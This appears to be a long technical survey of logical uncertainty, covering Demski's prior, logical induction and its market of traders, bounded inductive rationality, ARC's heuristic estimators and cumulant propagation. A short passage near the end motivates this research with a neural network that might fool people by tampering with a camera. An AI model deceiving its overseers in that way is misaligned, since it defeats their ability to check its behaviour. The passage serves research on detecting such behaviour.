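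Abram Demski's *Logical Prior Probability* (2012) assigns a prior probability to every sentence by building a theory at random. Demski draws sentences one at a time, short ones more often than long ones, and keeps each sentence unless it contradicts those already kept. The probability of φ is the chance that φ follows from the finished theory. No program can always tell whether a new sentence causes a contradiction, but a program can approximate the probabilities ever more closely. Demski also considers encoding sentences as bits and applying Solomonoff's universal prior, a standard method for predicting bit sequences that favors those short programs can produce. That method would ignore what the sentences mean, so after accepting a sentence it would still give some probability to the sentence's negation.

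In *Probabilities on Sentences in an Expressive Logic* (2012), Hutter, Lloyd, Ng and Uther start instead from a list of properties they want a prior to have. They translate the list into technical requirements and prove that some probabilities meet all of them. The list includes the condition on general claims, so Sawin and Demski's result applies, and no program can even approximate these probabilities.

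Neither prior learns well from statistics. In notes on a workshop at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Jeremy Hahn proposes a test. An agent that learns that 90% of a long list of statements are true should give each one a probability of about 0.9, unless logical constraints require a different value. A comment on the LessWrong post *Results from MIRI's December workshop* gives a case where Demski's prior fails. Suppose a property holds for exactly 90% of the numbers up to 10¹⁰⁰, and one of these numbers is picked by an arbitrary short formula. The probability that it has the property should be 0.9, but Demski's prior gives about 0.5. Because the formula is short, the random process will probably draw either the statement that this number has the property or its negation early on. The two are about equally long, so each is about equally likely to be drawn first, and the 90% figure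 rules out neither.

This is a serious fault in a bounded reasoner, because even someone who knew that a tenth of π's digits were 7s could not use that knowledge to bet on a particular digit. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016) started from a similar problem in *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty and the Benford Test*. About 30.1% of the terms in certain fast-growing sequences should begin with the digit 1, and they looked for an algorithm that learns to assign that probability to a leading 1 when it can't compute the term. Their later work on logical induction covers this case and many others with a single condition.

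### A market in sentences

Logical induction treats probabilities as prices. On day n, the reasoner posts a price Pₙ(φ) between $0 and $1 for every sentence φ, and must buy or sell shares at that price. A share is worth $1 if φ is true and nothing if φ is false, so a price of 70 cents means a probability of 70%. Meanwhile, a slow and reliable process publishes theorems. On day n it might publish every theorem that has a proof of at most n characters in Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for whole numbers.

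Traders bet against the reasoner. In one example, a trader buys four shares of "1 + 1 = 2" at 90 cents, sells three shares of "1 + 1 ≠ 2" at 5 cents and sells one share of Goldbach's conjecture at 98 cents. The order costs a net $2.47. The trader ends up 53 cents ahead if Goldbach's conjecture is true and $1.53 ahead if it is false.

Formally, a trader is a program that produces an order for each day. The number of shares ordered may depend on all prices so far, but only continuously, so a tiny change in price never causes a jump in the order. The program must also be efficient, meaning the time it takes to produce the order for day n grows no faster than some fixed power of n.

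Some shares never pay out, because the axioms may settle neither φ nor its negation. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore value a trader's holdings in every "world", where a world labels every sentence true or false in a way that respects "and", "or" and "not" and agrees with the theorems published so far. A trader exploits the prices if the value of its cash and shares, across all days and worlds, has a lower limit but no upper limit. For example, suppose the reasoner prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents every day, and the proof appears on day 100. A trader who buys one share a day never risks more than $50, and after the proof its profit grows by 50 cents a day forever.

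This way of valuing shares also exposes inconsistent prices for sentences whose shares never pay out. Suppose "φ or ψ" is provable but neither φ nor ψ is. Ten shares of φ at 20 cents and ten shares of ψ at 30 cents cost $5. Once "φ or ψ" has been proved, the shares are together worth at least $10 in every remaining world.

A reasoner meets the logical induction criterion, and is called a logical inductor, if no efficient trader can exploit its prices. The criterion is a weaker version of the bookmaker argument that Hacking's remedy undermined. A bookmaker who already knows a digit can still win a bet against a logical inductor, but no bookmaker with a quick method can win without limit while risking only a bounded amount.

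### How the prices are set

The reasoner has to choose prices that anticipate traders' orders, but those orders depend on the prices. Without the continuity rule, this could be impossible. For example, a sentence could state that its own price today is below 50 cents. A trader that bought at every price below 50 cents and sold at 50 cents or above would profit whatever price the reasoner chose. The rule excludes such a trader, because it requires any trader that buys at one price and sells at a higher one to do neither at some price in between.

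For a single trader, Garrabrant and colleagues start with any list of prices, add to each price the number of shares the trader would buy at those prices (or subtract the number it would sell), and cut off the results at 0 and 1. This map from price lists to price lists is continuous, so by Brouwer's fixed point theorem some list maps to itself. With that list, the trader buys only shares that cost $1 and sells only shares that cost nothing, so it can't profit in any world. A computer can approximate the list by trying candidates until the trader's possible gain on day n is at most 2⁻ⁿ dollars, which limits its total gain over all days to $1.

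The algorithm numbers the efficient traders and merges them all into one. Trader k joins on day k. For each budget of b dollars, the algorithm adds a copy of trader k with weight 2⁻ᵏ⁻ᵇ and scales down the copy's orders so that it can't lose more than b dollars. If any efficient trader could exploit the prices, the merged trader could too, and the algorithm chooses prices that make this impossible.

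For example, suppose that at price p one trader wants to buy 0.7 − p shares and another wants to buy 0.4 − p, with weights of 1/2 and 1/4. Their weighted orders cancel at a price of 0.6, which is the weighted average of 0.7 and 0.4. Traders who keep losing run out of money and stop affecting prices, while successful traders can place larger orders, so prices come to reflect the methods that have predicted well.

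### What follows from the criterion

Garrabrant and colleagues list seventeen properties that various writers have wanted from a reasoner under logical uncertainty. They designed their algorithm to meet two of them, computability and resistance to exploitation, and proved that ten others follow. This is their main evidence that the criterion captures part of what good reasoning is. Some of the central theorems are:

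| Theorem | What it guarantees for a logical inductor |
|---|---|
| Convergence | The price of every sentence approaches a limit. |
| Limit coherence | These limits satisfy Gaifman's three conditions. |
| Provability induction | If an efficient program lists theorems φ₁, φ₂, φ₃ and so on, then Pₙ(φₙ) tends to 1, however long their proofs are. |
| Exclusive and exhaustive relationships | If exactly one sentence in each group of three is provably true, and an efficient program lists the groups, the three prices in the nth group add up to nearly 1 by day n. |
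| Pseudorandom frequencies | If a fraction p of a sequence is true and no efficient method finds a further pattern, Pₙ(φₙ) tends to p. |
| Recurring unbiasedness | On an efficiently listed sequence of decidable sentences, the average difference between price and truth value comes arbitrarily close to 0 again and again. |
| Non-dogmatism | If the axioms neither prove nor refute a sentence, its limiting price is strictly between 0 and 1. |

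Other theorems concern the reasoner's beliefs about its own present and future prices.

Provability induction is the clearest example of learning to trust statements before they are proved. A very slow program might output 0, 1 or 2 on every input, even though the axioms can't prove that it always does. For each n, running the program would prove the statement "the output on input n is 0, 1 or 2", but that may take far longer than n days. If the price of the nth statement on day n fell below 95 cents infinitely often, a trader could repeatedly buy a share, wait for the proof and collect at least 5 cents. The prices must therefore rise towards $1 long before the proofs arrive. Garrabrant and colleagues compare the reasoner to G. H. Hardy, who learned to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved formulas after verifying enough earlier ones.

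### A distant digit of π

Let φₙ be the statement that the digit of π at position A(n, n) is a 7, where A is the Ackermann function. This function grows so quickly that nobody could write out A(4, 4) in full. Each statement is short, and a long enough calculation would in principle settle it.

Suppose the reasoner priced φₙ at 8 cents or less on infinitely many days n. A trader could buy one share on such a day, wait until the published theorems settled that digit, and then buy the next cheap share. The trader would never have more than 8 cents at stake on an unsettled digit. If one in ten of its shares paid out $1, it would gain at least 2 cents per purchase on average, or about $20 after a thousand purchases. An unlucky start could cost it only a limited amount, while its profit would grow without limit. If the price were too high infinitely often, a trader could profit in the same way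 by selling. The price of φₙ on day n must therefore tend to 10 cents. The price of each φₙ later moves to $0 or $1, when the calculation finishes.

This derivation assumes that one in ten of the trader's purchases pays out, whatever efficient rule the trader uses to choose them. Nobody has proved this for π, or even that each digit appears a tenth of the time in the long run. If a quick method for predicting these digits exists, some trader uses it, and the prices must come to match its predictions. The 10% is therefore defeasible, much like an estimate from the presumption of independence.

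Under Good's rules, a reasoner could assign probability 9/10 to a 7 at every position until someone calculated the digits. A logical inductor can't do that indefinitely, but it can assign 9/10 to a 7 at any single position. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a logical inductor remains one even if all its probabilities are changed on any finite number of days, for instance by setting them all to 0 on day 23.

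Correlated statements also make it difficult to judge a reasoner by its record. Garrabrant and colleagues describe sentences in blocks of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on. The sentences in a block are all true if a particular remote digit of π is even, and all false otherwise. Someone who can't predict the digits should give each sentence a probability of 50%. But the latest block always contains about 90% of the sentences so far, so at the end of a block the proportion of true sentences is either above 90% or below 10%. A reasoner with the right probabilities then looks badly calibrated.

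Heuristic arguments about primes may have a similar problem. Many of them rest on the same random model, so Maier's theorem counted against many predictions at once. A hundred successful predictions from one model are weaker evidence for its next prediction than a hundred independent successes would be.

### Limits of logical induction

Garrabrant and colleagues describe their result as "a theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical account" of logical uncertainty. The theorems guarantee good probabilities eventually, but give no useful bound on when. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) likewise criticizes the theory for giving no effective estimate of how much computation a reasoner needs for a given task.

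If the construction lists traders as programs in order of length, a method written in 100 bytes comes after about 2⁸⁰⁰ others, so it would join the market after more than 10²⁴⁰ days, with a minuscule weight. Finding the prices is also extremely slow, because if the merged trader deals in m sentences, the computer may have to check 2ᵐ combinations of truth values for each candidate list of prices.

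Garrabrant and colleagues don't intend anyone to run the algorithm. They compare it to Solomonoff's method for predicting data, which is uncomputable but serves as an ideal for practical methods to approximate. This is a reasonable defence of the theory, but the ideal allows a reasoner to assign any probabilities on the first billion days, so we can't use it to judge whether a reasoner is doing well today.

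The more important limit for heuristic arguments is that a logical inductor learns from past cases and does not follow arguments. Suppose one trader uses the Hardy–Littlewood formula to bet on how many twin primes lie in various ranges, and another trader bets the opposite way. Each trader's influence on the prices depends on its starting weight and its winnings. After enough counts, the first trader will have won its bets, and the prices will agree with the formula even for ranges that nobody has counted. Before then, the logical induction criterion does not require the half-page argument for the formula to affect the prices at all.

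Mathematicians also rely on experience to decide which arguments to trust, as the history of Cramér's model shows. But someone who reads the derivation can see why divisibility by 3 contributes a factor of 3/4, and can adapt the argument to a new pattern of primes before seeing any data on it. A logical inductor can do this only if one of its traders already works this way and has made enough money to influence the market's prices.

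The twin prime conjecture is harder still, because no count of twin primes can settle it. Garrabrant and colleagues open their paper by asking how much Yitang Zhang's bound on gaps between primes should raise our confidence in the conjecture. Their theorems don't give a number, because they constrain prices over infinite sequences of statements or in the limit, but the question is about one statement at one time. If the conjecture is true but unprovable, even its limiting price is below $1.

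Similarly, if Conway's sequence starting from 8 never returns to 8 but the axioms can't prove this, the price of "it never returns" approaches a limit below $1. But Garrabrant and colleagues show that for any computable function f, however fast it grows, the price on day n of "it returns within f(n) steps" tends to 0. The logical inductor would become nearly certain that the sequence doesn't return within any such period, while still doubting somewhat that it never returns.

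### From probabilities to decisions

A logical inductor doesn't make decisions, not even about which statements are worth more thought. *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) applies a similar kind of test to choices. This is harder because an agent usually sees only the reward of the option it took, whereas the published theorems eventually settle every decidable sentence, whether or not anyone bet on it.

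In this theory, a hypothesis recommends an option and promises a reward. Roughly, a rational agent has to test every efficiently computable hypothesis infinitely often and follow those that keep their promises of high rewards. For example, suppose that each day an agent can take either 15 cents or a ticket that pays $1 if a new remote digit of π is a 7. One hypothesis recommends the ticket and promises 30 cents. When the agent tests it, the tickets return about 10 cents on average, so the agent stops relying on it. Another hypothesis recommends the 15 cents and promises 15 cents, which the agent receives each time. If the ticket paid $2 instead, a hypothesis that recommended it and promised 20 cents would keep its promise, and the agent would learn to take the ticket. In general, Oesterheld and colleagues prove that such agents learn to value random and pseudorandom lotteries at their expected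 reward. A gambler like Hacking's could therefore learn sensible stakes for such bets without computing the digits.

Oesterheld and colleagues' second reason to reject logical omniscience is that it leads to contradictions when the environment contains a description of the agent. Suppose an agent can take 50 cents or open a box, and someone has put $1 in the box if and only if an accurate program predicted that the agent would leave it closed. An agent that knew every logical fact would know whether the box was full. If it was full, the agent would open it, so the program would have predicted this and the box would have been empty. If it was empty, the agent would take the 50 cents, so the box would have been full. An agent that only compares promised rewards with actual rewards avoids this contradiction. It tests the hypotheses that recommend opening the box, and stops following those whose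 promised rewards are higher than the rewards it gets.

Games raise the same issue, since each player tries to predict the others. Oesterheld and colleagues prove a folk theorem about the strategies their agents can converge to. Folk theorems typically show that repeated play can sustain any outcome that gives each player more than they could secure alone. Many games have a wide range of such outcomes, including cooperation and various unequal bargains, so knowing that all the players are rational in this sense would not be enough to predict what they will do.

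The theory is best suited to agents that face many similar decisions and can recover from mistakes. Like logical induction, it constrains behaviour in the long run but not any single choice. It also assumes that the agent survives testing its hypotheses. If a hypothesis predicts a large reward for an irreversible action, the agent can find out that the prediction is false only by taking the action.

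## What must a formal system for heuristic arguments do?

A logical inductor's probabilities would come to match the half-page argument about twin primes only after the argument's predictions had won enough bets. Christiano and colleagues want a program that takes the argument itself as input and immediately outputs that there are almost certainly infinitely many twin primes. The program should revise this only if someone supplies another argument that undermines one of the presumptions of independence and leads to a different estimate. The group had no such program in 2022, and its paper is mostly an attempt to state what one would have to do.

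### Proof verifiers and heuristic estimators

*Formalizing the Presumption of Independence* starts from the proof verifier, a program that checks formal proofs. It takes a statement and a purported proof, and returns "true" if the proof is valid, "false" if it is a valid disproof, and "unknown" if it is neither. A heuristic estimator, written Ẽ(X, π₁, …, πₙ), takes a mathematical quantity X and a set of heuristic arguments π₁ to πₙ, and always returns a best guess of X, never "unknown". When X stands for the truth of a statement, the guess is a probability.

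Before it receives any arguments, the estimator returns a default, which may be very bad. Christiano and colleagues mention a crude default that multiplies the probabilities of a statement's parts. Goldbach's conjecture amounts to infinitely many claims, one for each even number, so its default probability would be 0. Raising it would require an argument, such as that large even numbers have many chances to be the sum of two primes.

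A proof verifier needs only one proof, because a valid proof settles the question. The estimator takes a set of arguments, because a heuristic argument doesn't settle the question and others may conflict with it. If Alice gives a reason to think a statement is true and Bob gives a reason to think it is false, the estimator has to combine them.

Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators*, stress that a heuristic estimator's output is only as sophisticated as the arguments it is given, since it does not have to find arguments itself. Their example is the sum of the sixth digits after the decimal point of √101, √102, ..., √120. With no information about these digits, the estimator uses an average of 4.5 for each and estimates the sum as 20 × 4.5 = 90. A proof that the digit for √101 is 5 changes the estimate to 5 + 19 × 4.5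 = 90.5, and a proof that the digit for √102 is 4 brings it back to 90. After proofs of all twenty digits, the estimate equals the true sum, 78.

An argument can also give partial information. If it shows only that √101 lies between 10.049875 and 10.049879, the sixth digit must be 5, 6, 7 or 8, and the estimate becomes 6.5 + 19 × 4.5 = 92. This is further from 78 than the default was, even though the argument is correct.

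### Six requirements

A program could handle digits this way and still give absurd answers to other questions. Christiano and colleagues therefore propose six general requirements, in which a, b and c are constants and π* is an additional argument.

| Requirement | Condition |
|---|---|
| Constants | Ẽ(c, π₁, …, πₙ) = c |
| Linearity | Ẽ(aX + bY, π₁, …, πₙ) = aẼ(X, π₁, …, πₙ) + bẼ(Y, π₁, …, πₙ) |
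| Respect for proofs | For any proof that X ≥ 0, there is an argument π* such that Ẽ(X, π*, π₁, …, πₙ) ≥ 0, whatever the other arguments are |
| Indifference to irrelevant arguments | If π* is irrelevant to X, then Ẽ(X, π*, π₁, …, πₙ) = Ẽ(X, π₁, …, πₙ) |
| Indifference to order and repetition | If two lists contain the same arguments, Ẽ(X, π₁, …, πₙ) = Ẽ(X, π′₁, …, π′ₘ) |
| Presumption of independence | If π₁, …, πₙ give no reason to think that X and Y are related, then Ẽ(XY, π₁, …, πₙ) = Ẽ(X, π₁, …, πₙ) × Ẽ(Y, π₁, …, πₙ) |

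The constants and linearity requirements make the estimates behave like expectations. By linearity, for example, the estimated number of twin primes up to 2,000 must equal the estimate up to 1,000 plus the estimate from 1,001 to 2,000. The two requirements do not force the program to do arithmetic unprompted. Its estimate of 2 must be 2, but its estimate of 2 × 2 may differ from 4 until it is given an argument that computes the product.

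Respect for proofs makes heuristic arguments at least as powerful as proofs in some chosen proof system. The condition is stated only for proofs that X ≥ 0, but linearity extends it to other bounds and to equalities. A proof that X is at most 10 also proves that 10 − X ≥ 0, so the estimate of X cannot exceed 10. If someone proves that X = Y, then X − Y and Y − X are both at least 0, so the estimates of X and Y must be equal.

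Indifference to irrelevant arguments and the presumption of independence have only been stated informally. Nobody has defined when an argument is irrelevant to X, or when a set of arguments gives no reason to think that X and Y are related. Yet these two do the most to determine which number the estimator should return. The other four mainly constrain how its estimates relate to one another, much as Gaifman's conditions do for probabilities, and they allow many different estimates. Christiano and colleagues knew of no estimator that met all six, and they did not claim that meeting them would be enough to make an estimator reasonable.

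### Two poor estimators

Even so, the requirements are strong enough to rule out some natural ideas. Suppose an estimator accepts only proofs that X lies between two numbers. It takes the highest proven lower bound and the lowest proven upper bound, and returns their midpoint. Reordering or repeating the proofs doesn't change the estimate, which always lies within the proven bounds.

Now let A and B each be 0 or 1, with definitions so complicated that nobody can prove anything else about them. The midpoint estimate of A is 1/2, which is sensible. But the product AB is also either 0 or 1, so its estimate is 1/2 as well, whereas the presumption of independence would give 1/4. The estimator also returns 1/2 for A(1 − B), (1 − A)B and (1 − A)(1 − B). It is easy to prove that the four products sum to 1, since exactly one of them equals 1. But their estimates add up to 2, which violates linearity.

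Another poor estimator treats all the gates of a circuit as independent. For the three-bit circuit described earlier, it gives 30/64 when the true probability is 2/8. That would be acceptable as a default, but the estimator cannot use an argument to improve on it. Checking all eight possible inputs proves that the answer is 2/8, and respect for proofs requires the estimator to give 2/8 once it is given that proof, but it still gives 30/64. The fault is even clearer in the circuit "z AND z", which provably always has the same value as z. The estimator gives 1/2 for z but 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4 for "z AND z".

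Christiano and colleagues describe how a better estimator would behave. Suppose an argument proves that a circuit outputs 1 only when ten intermediate values are all 1, and that each is equally likely to be 0 or 1. If the values seem unrelated, the estimate should be about 1/1,024. If another argument proves that two of them are almost always equal, the estimate should rise to about 1/512. In cumulant propagation, the most developed attempt in the 2022 paper, the arguments specify which correlations to track in this way. It meets every requirement except respect for proofs.

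### What the formal requirements leave open

Neyman (2024), in *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology*, designed an algorithm for circuits that satisfies linearity and comes as close as one likes to meeting the requirement of respect for proofs. It turns each proof into a constraint on the probabilities of various circuits, then finds values that satisfy all the constraints. Usually many sets of values would work, and the algorithm's choice among them is arbitrary.

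If the algorithm instead averages over all the permitted sets, which seems fairer, irrelevant information can change its estimates. For example, if it knows only that three circuits' probabilities of outputting 1 lie between 0 and 1, the average gives each of them 1/2. Suppose a fourth circuit outputs 1 exactly when the other three all do. Its probability can't exceed any of theirs, and must be at least their sum minus 2. These bounds hold for any three circuits, so they give the algorithm no information about these three in particular. Yet including them raises its estimate for each of the three from 1/2 to 14/25, or 56%, because higher probabilities for the three circuits leave, on balance, a wider range for the fourth and so get more weight in the average. Something has clearly gone wrong, but Neyman finds it difficult to say in general what makes information irrelevant.

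Neyman also proves that, unless P = PP, no fast algorithm can satisfy linearity and respect for proofs while keeping its estimates for all circuits between 0 and 1, as probabilities must be. The estimates would have to stay in this range even without a separate argument about each circuit. If P = PP, computers could quickly solve counting problems that almost all computer scientists consider infeasible.

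The proof uses formulas with k clauses like "x₁ is true, or x₂ is false, or x₅ is true". Random values satisfy such a clause 7/8 of the time. Neyman builds a circuit whose inputs include the variables and switches that set each position in each clause to "is true" or "is false". It is easy to prove that the whole formula holds with probability exactly (7/8)ᵏ over all settings of the variables and switches. It is also easy to prove that the circuit outputs 0 whenever a particular clause fails, and 8k short proofs cover every way this can happen.

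Suppose an estimator has all these proofs. By linearity, its estimates for the complete inputs that violate a given clause must average 0, and since none can be negative, each is 0. The estimate for every other input can be at most 1. The average over all inputs has to be (7/8)ᵏ, which is the proportion of inputs that satisfy every clause, so the estimate for each input that satisfies every clause must be 1. The estimator is therefore right about every input. By linearity, it also gives the exact proportion of inputs that satisfy any formula, and computing that is one of the infeasible counting problems.

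So a fast estimator that meets both requirements must sometimes give a circuit a "probability" below 0 or above 1, which nobody could use as a betting rate. Neyman does not see this as a reason to give up, but he says he is not convinced that these are the right requirements.

### An acceptance test

Christiano and colleagues also propose judging estimators by examples. Each example consists of a quantity X, an informal argument about it that seems clearly valid, and the estimate μ that the argument supports. X might be the number of twin primes below 2²⁵⁶, with the Hardy–Littlewood figure as μ. To pass, the estimator must allow a formal version π of the argument such that

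Ẽ(X, π, π₁, …, πₙ) ≈ μ for every set of further arguments π₁, …, πₙ.

The condition requires the estimator to reproduce the informal estimate when there are no further arguments, and to stay close to it when someone adds arguments designed to mislead.

For most quantities this would be too strict, because a good heuristic argument is still open to revision. Christiano and colleagues therefore want examples in which a large revision would astonish experts, so that any argument for such a revision is probably spurious. The test then depends on the experts being right. Experts trusted Cramér's model on short intervals for about fifty years. If they had written a test in 1960 that included prime counts in such intervals, an estimator that responded correctly to Maier's argument would have failed it.

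It is easy to design an estimator that accepts good arguments if it may also accept bad ones. Suppose an estimator let people prove any property of the primes, and then treated the primes as a random set with that property. Christiano and colleagues point out that people could use this way of correcting Cramér's model to reach any conclusion. One such property is that a set either matches the list of primes up to a million or contains no two numbers that differ by 2 between 10¹² and 10¹² + 10⁶. The primes have this property because they match the list. A random set from Cramér's model matches the list with a probability below e⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰, but has no such pairs with a much larger probability, about e⁻¹³⁰⁰. A random set with the property therefore almost certainly has no such pairs, so the estimator would predict no twin primes in that range, where the Hardy–Littlewood formula gives about 1,700.

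Anyone could pass the test on a known list of examples by writing the answers into the program. The estimator therefore has to work on examples its designers did not use, and Christiano and colleagues planned to keep a large private set of these. Alternatively, they suggested looking for a very simple estimator, which would have no room for a list of answers. They expected even a narrow domain to be difficult. Many conjectures in number theory need their own arguments rather than a standard model, and Christiano and colleagues believed that every fully precise estimator then in existence would also accept spurious arguments for false conclusions.

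### Deductive and inductive estimates

The definition of a heuristic estimator allows sampling, but Christiano and colleagues are mainly interested in deductive estimates, which are derived from the definition of a quantity without assuming that unseen cases resemble seen ones. They call estimates that rely on that assumption inductive.

The Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* illustrates the difference with the Liouville function λ, which equals +1 if a number has an even number of prime factors, counting repeats, and −1 if it has an odd number. So λ(6) = +1 because 6 = 2 × 3, and λ(8) = −1 because 8 = 2 × 2 × 2. The task is to estimate the average of λ over the whole numbers up to 2³⁰, or about a billion. Suppose someone evaluates λ at 1,000 of these numbers, and the values add up to 40.

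Sampling divides the sum of the values seen by their number, so its estimate of the average is 40/1,000 = 0.04. A deductive estimate can start from the presumption that λ is +1 as often as −1 and that its values at different numbers are uncorrelated. Each of the 2³⁰ terms then has a default estimate of 0. Evaluating a term replaces its 0 with +1 or −1 and does not change the other estimates, as with the digits of the square roots. The estimated total is therefore 40, and the estimated average is 40/2³⁰, or about 0.00000004.

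If the values do behave like coin flips, the average of 1,000 of them typically differs from 0 by about 1/√1,000, or 0.03, so a sample average of 0.04 is unremarkable. The average of all 2³⁰ values typically differs from 0 by only about 0.00003, so the deductive estimate should be about a thousand times more accurate than the sample average.

This advantage depends on the two presumptions. Mathematicians have proved that λ is balanced in the long run, but not that its values are uncorrelated. The Alignment Research Center concedes in its post that an estimator like this could perform terribly. Christiano and colleagues consider a function that gives 7 at each of 1,000 random inputs. If there are 2²⁵⁶ possible inputs and the default is 0, these values hardly change the deductive estimate of the average, although anyone looking at the data would say 7. The Center responds that some structure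 must explain all those sevens, and that someone could supply it to the estimator as advice.

The methods also differ in how much they depend on how the cases were chosen. If someone reports only numbers at which λ is +1, a thousand of them give a sample average of 1, while the deductive estimate is 1,000/2³⁰, or about one millionth. The distinction depends on whether the program draws conclusions about terms it has not evaluated, not on whether it uses randomness. A deductive estimator may choose at random which terms to evaluate, and a sampling program may follow a fixed rule that only looks random.

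### Reasons for wanting deductive estimates

For many purposes, sampling is better. Christiano and colleagues accept that seeing a circuit output 1 on 1,000 random inputs is more convincing than a heuristic argument for the same conclusion, because no overlooked relation can undermine the sampling evidence. But sampling does not show why the circuit outputs 1. It would give the same result if a cryptographer had scrambled the circuit so that nobody could tell how it worked. Proving efficiently that the output is always 1 would require unscrambling the circuit. The proof would also show which features of the circuit matter, and therefore how to change the rest without affecting the output.

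Christiano and colleagues think heuristic arguments can explain things as proofs do, but without the certainty. They suspect that if there are infinitely many twin primes, the half-page argument explains why, and no further fact about primes is needed. They present this as an intuition.

They also have more practical reasons. Sampling is hopeless for very rare events, as with SHA-256. Researchers have formalized inductive reasoning much further than the deductive part, which may obey simpler rules, as logic does. Another reason is their interest in neural networks. A network might predict that a camera will show a smiling face because it predicts that a smiling person will be in the room, or because it predicts that someone will tamper with the camera. Samples of its predictions look the same in both cases. The Alignment Research Center's post adds that training optimizes a network to look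 good to people, and quite possibly to fool them, so it is risky to assume that its unseen behaviour resembles what they have seen.

### The missing definition

The main objection is that "deductive" has no formal definition. Christiano and colleagues explain it by analogy with cause and effect. A person can reason forwards from rain to wet streets, or backwards from wet streets to rain. Similarly, a circuit's definition determines its structure, which in turn determines its outputs. A deductive estimate works forwards from the definition, while sampling works backwards from some outputs to an unidentified structure and then predicts the other outputs.

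The Alignment Research Center now uses "mechanistic" for deductive estimators of what a computation does on average. Its matching sampling principle is the conjecture that these estimators can do at least as well as sampling for the same amount of computation. The Center admits that "mechanistic" has no clear definition either. Its working rule is never to assume that unseen behaviour looks like seen behaviour, "for any object". Without the phrase "for any object", one could derive a complicated object from a neural network, test it on 100 samples, and claim not to have sampled the network.

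This rule is clear enough for the Liouville example, but an estimate can satisfy it without explaining anything. Checking all 2ⁿ inputs of a circuit assumes nothing about unseen cases, so it counts as deductive. But it only replaces the question of why the circuit always outputs 1 with the question of why every check succeeded. Christiano and colleagues call this a valid but bad explanation, and suggest that a measure of quality should penalize long arguments.

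The rule also leaves the origin of the defaults unclear. A mathematician might presume that λ averages 0 because they have no reason to expect one sign more than the other, or because λ has averaged close to 0 wherever anyone has computed it, which is induction at an earlier stage. The estimate is 40/2³⁰ in both cases. Someone could therefore tune an estimator's defaults on known results and submit it to the acceptance test as deductive, and the test would have no formal criterion for rejecting it.

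## How does cumulant propagation work, and where does it break down?

Cumulant propagation, from the 2022 paper by Christiano and colleagues, estimates the average output of an arithmetic circuit, which is like a Boolean circuit except that it computes with real numbers instead of bits. Each node is an input, a constant, the sum of two earlier nodes or the product of two earlier nodes. The inputs are independent draws from the standard Gaussian distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. (The variance is the average squared distance from the mean.)

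Sums are easy because the average of a sum is the sum of the averages, but the average of a product depends on how the factors are related. Christiano and colleagues (2024) say that the core difficulty of arithmetic circuits already appears in the average of a product of related Gaussian variables. When these variables have mean 0, the exact answer is a sum with one term for each way of dividing them into pairs, so twenty variables give 654,729,075 terms.

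A small circuit illustrates the method. It has one input, z, and three product gates, which compute z² = z × z, then z³ = z × z², then z⁴ = z × z³. The true averages of z², z³ and z⁴ are 1, 0 and 3.

### Tracking means

The simplest version, mean propagation, estimates each node's mean. An input has mean 0, and a constant is its own mean. At a sum gate, it adds the two means. At a product gate, it multiplies them, using the presumption of independence.

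Since z has mean 0, the estimate for z² is 0 × 0 = 0, and the estimates for z³ and z⁴ are also 0. The program treats z × z as a product of two unrelated numbers. This is the same mistake as giving "z AND z" a probability of 1/4.

### Tracking covariances

The covariance of two variables, Cov(A, B) = E[AB] − E[A]E[B], is exactly the error in estimating E[AB] under the presumption of independence. A program that tracks Cov(A, B) can therefore compute E[AB] correctly by adding the covariance to E[A]E[B]. The covariance of a variable with itself is its variance.

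Later gates may need the covariance of AB with some other node C, and this depends on how all three variables behave together. Covariance propagation presumes that A, B and C are jointly Gaussian, which gives the rule

Cov(AB, C) = E[A]Cov(B, C) + E[B]Cov(A, C).

The variance of AB has a separate formula, also taken from the Gaussian case. Christiano and colleagues give two reasons for presuming that the variables are jointly Gaussian. First, among all distributions with the same means and covariances, the Gaussian has the highest entropy, a measure of uncertainty, so in that sense it assumes the least. Second, if the variables are not jointly Gaussian, it isn't clear whether the estimate should be higher or lower.

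In the example, z has variance 1, so the estimate for z² is 0 × 0 + 1 = 1. The rule gives Cov(z², z) = 0, so the estimate for z³ is 0. Both estimates are correct. But for the covariance of z³ with z, the rule gives E[z]Cov(z², z) + E[z²]Cov(z, z) = 0 + 1 = 1, when the true value is 3. The estimate for z⁴ is therefore 1 instead of 3. The presumption fails because z² is never negative, so z and z² are not jointly Gaussian.

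Tracking more cumulants can also make an estimate worse. The true average of z⁴ − 3z² is 0, which mean propagation gets right by luck, while covariance propagation gives 1 − 3 = −2. Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that it is easy to build circuits on which covariance propagation is worse than nothing. They found that it was often much more reasonable than mean propagation on small random circuits and shallow neural networks, but did not report those experiments. The Alignment Research Center has since applied cumulant propagation to wide neural networks with random weights, and *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* describes the method as more efficient than sampling.

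### Tracking higher cumulants

A cumulant does for larger groups of variables what covariance does for two. It measures the part of their joint behaviour that is not due to any smaller group. The cumulant of one variable is its mean, and the cumulant of two is their covariance. For three variables, the cumulant κ(X, Y, Z) is whatever remains in this equation after accounting for the means and covariances:

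E[XYZ] = E[X]E[Y]E[Z] + E[X]Cov(Y, Z) + E[Y]Cov(X, Z) + E[Z]Cov(X, Y) + κ(X, Y, Z).

The right-hand side has one term for each way of dividing the three variables into groups, and the same pattern defines the cumulants of four or more variables. For example, let X and Y be independent fair coin flips that count as +1 or −1, and let Z = XY. Each variable has mean 0, and any two are independent, so all the covariances are 0. But XYZ is always 1, so κ(X, Y, Z) = 1.

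If a set of variables splits into two groups that are independent of each other, the joint cumulant of the set is 0. Christiano and colleagues therefore extend the presumption of independence to larger sets of variables by presuming that a cumulant is 0 until someone points out an interaction. They don't think this default is ultimately right, but they consider it better than nothing.

The program needs a rule for each type of gate. In this table, C and D are earlier nodes.

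| Quantity | For a sum gate A + B | For a product gate AB |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | E[A] + E[B] | E[A]E[B] + Cov(A, B) |
| Covariance with C | Cov(A, C) + Cov(B, C) | E[A]Cov(B, C) + E[B]Cov(A, C) + κ(A, B, C) |
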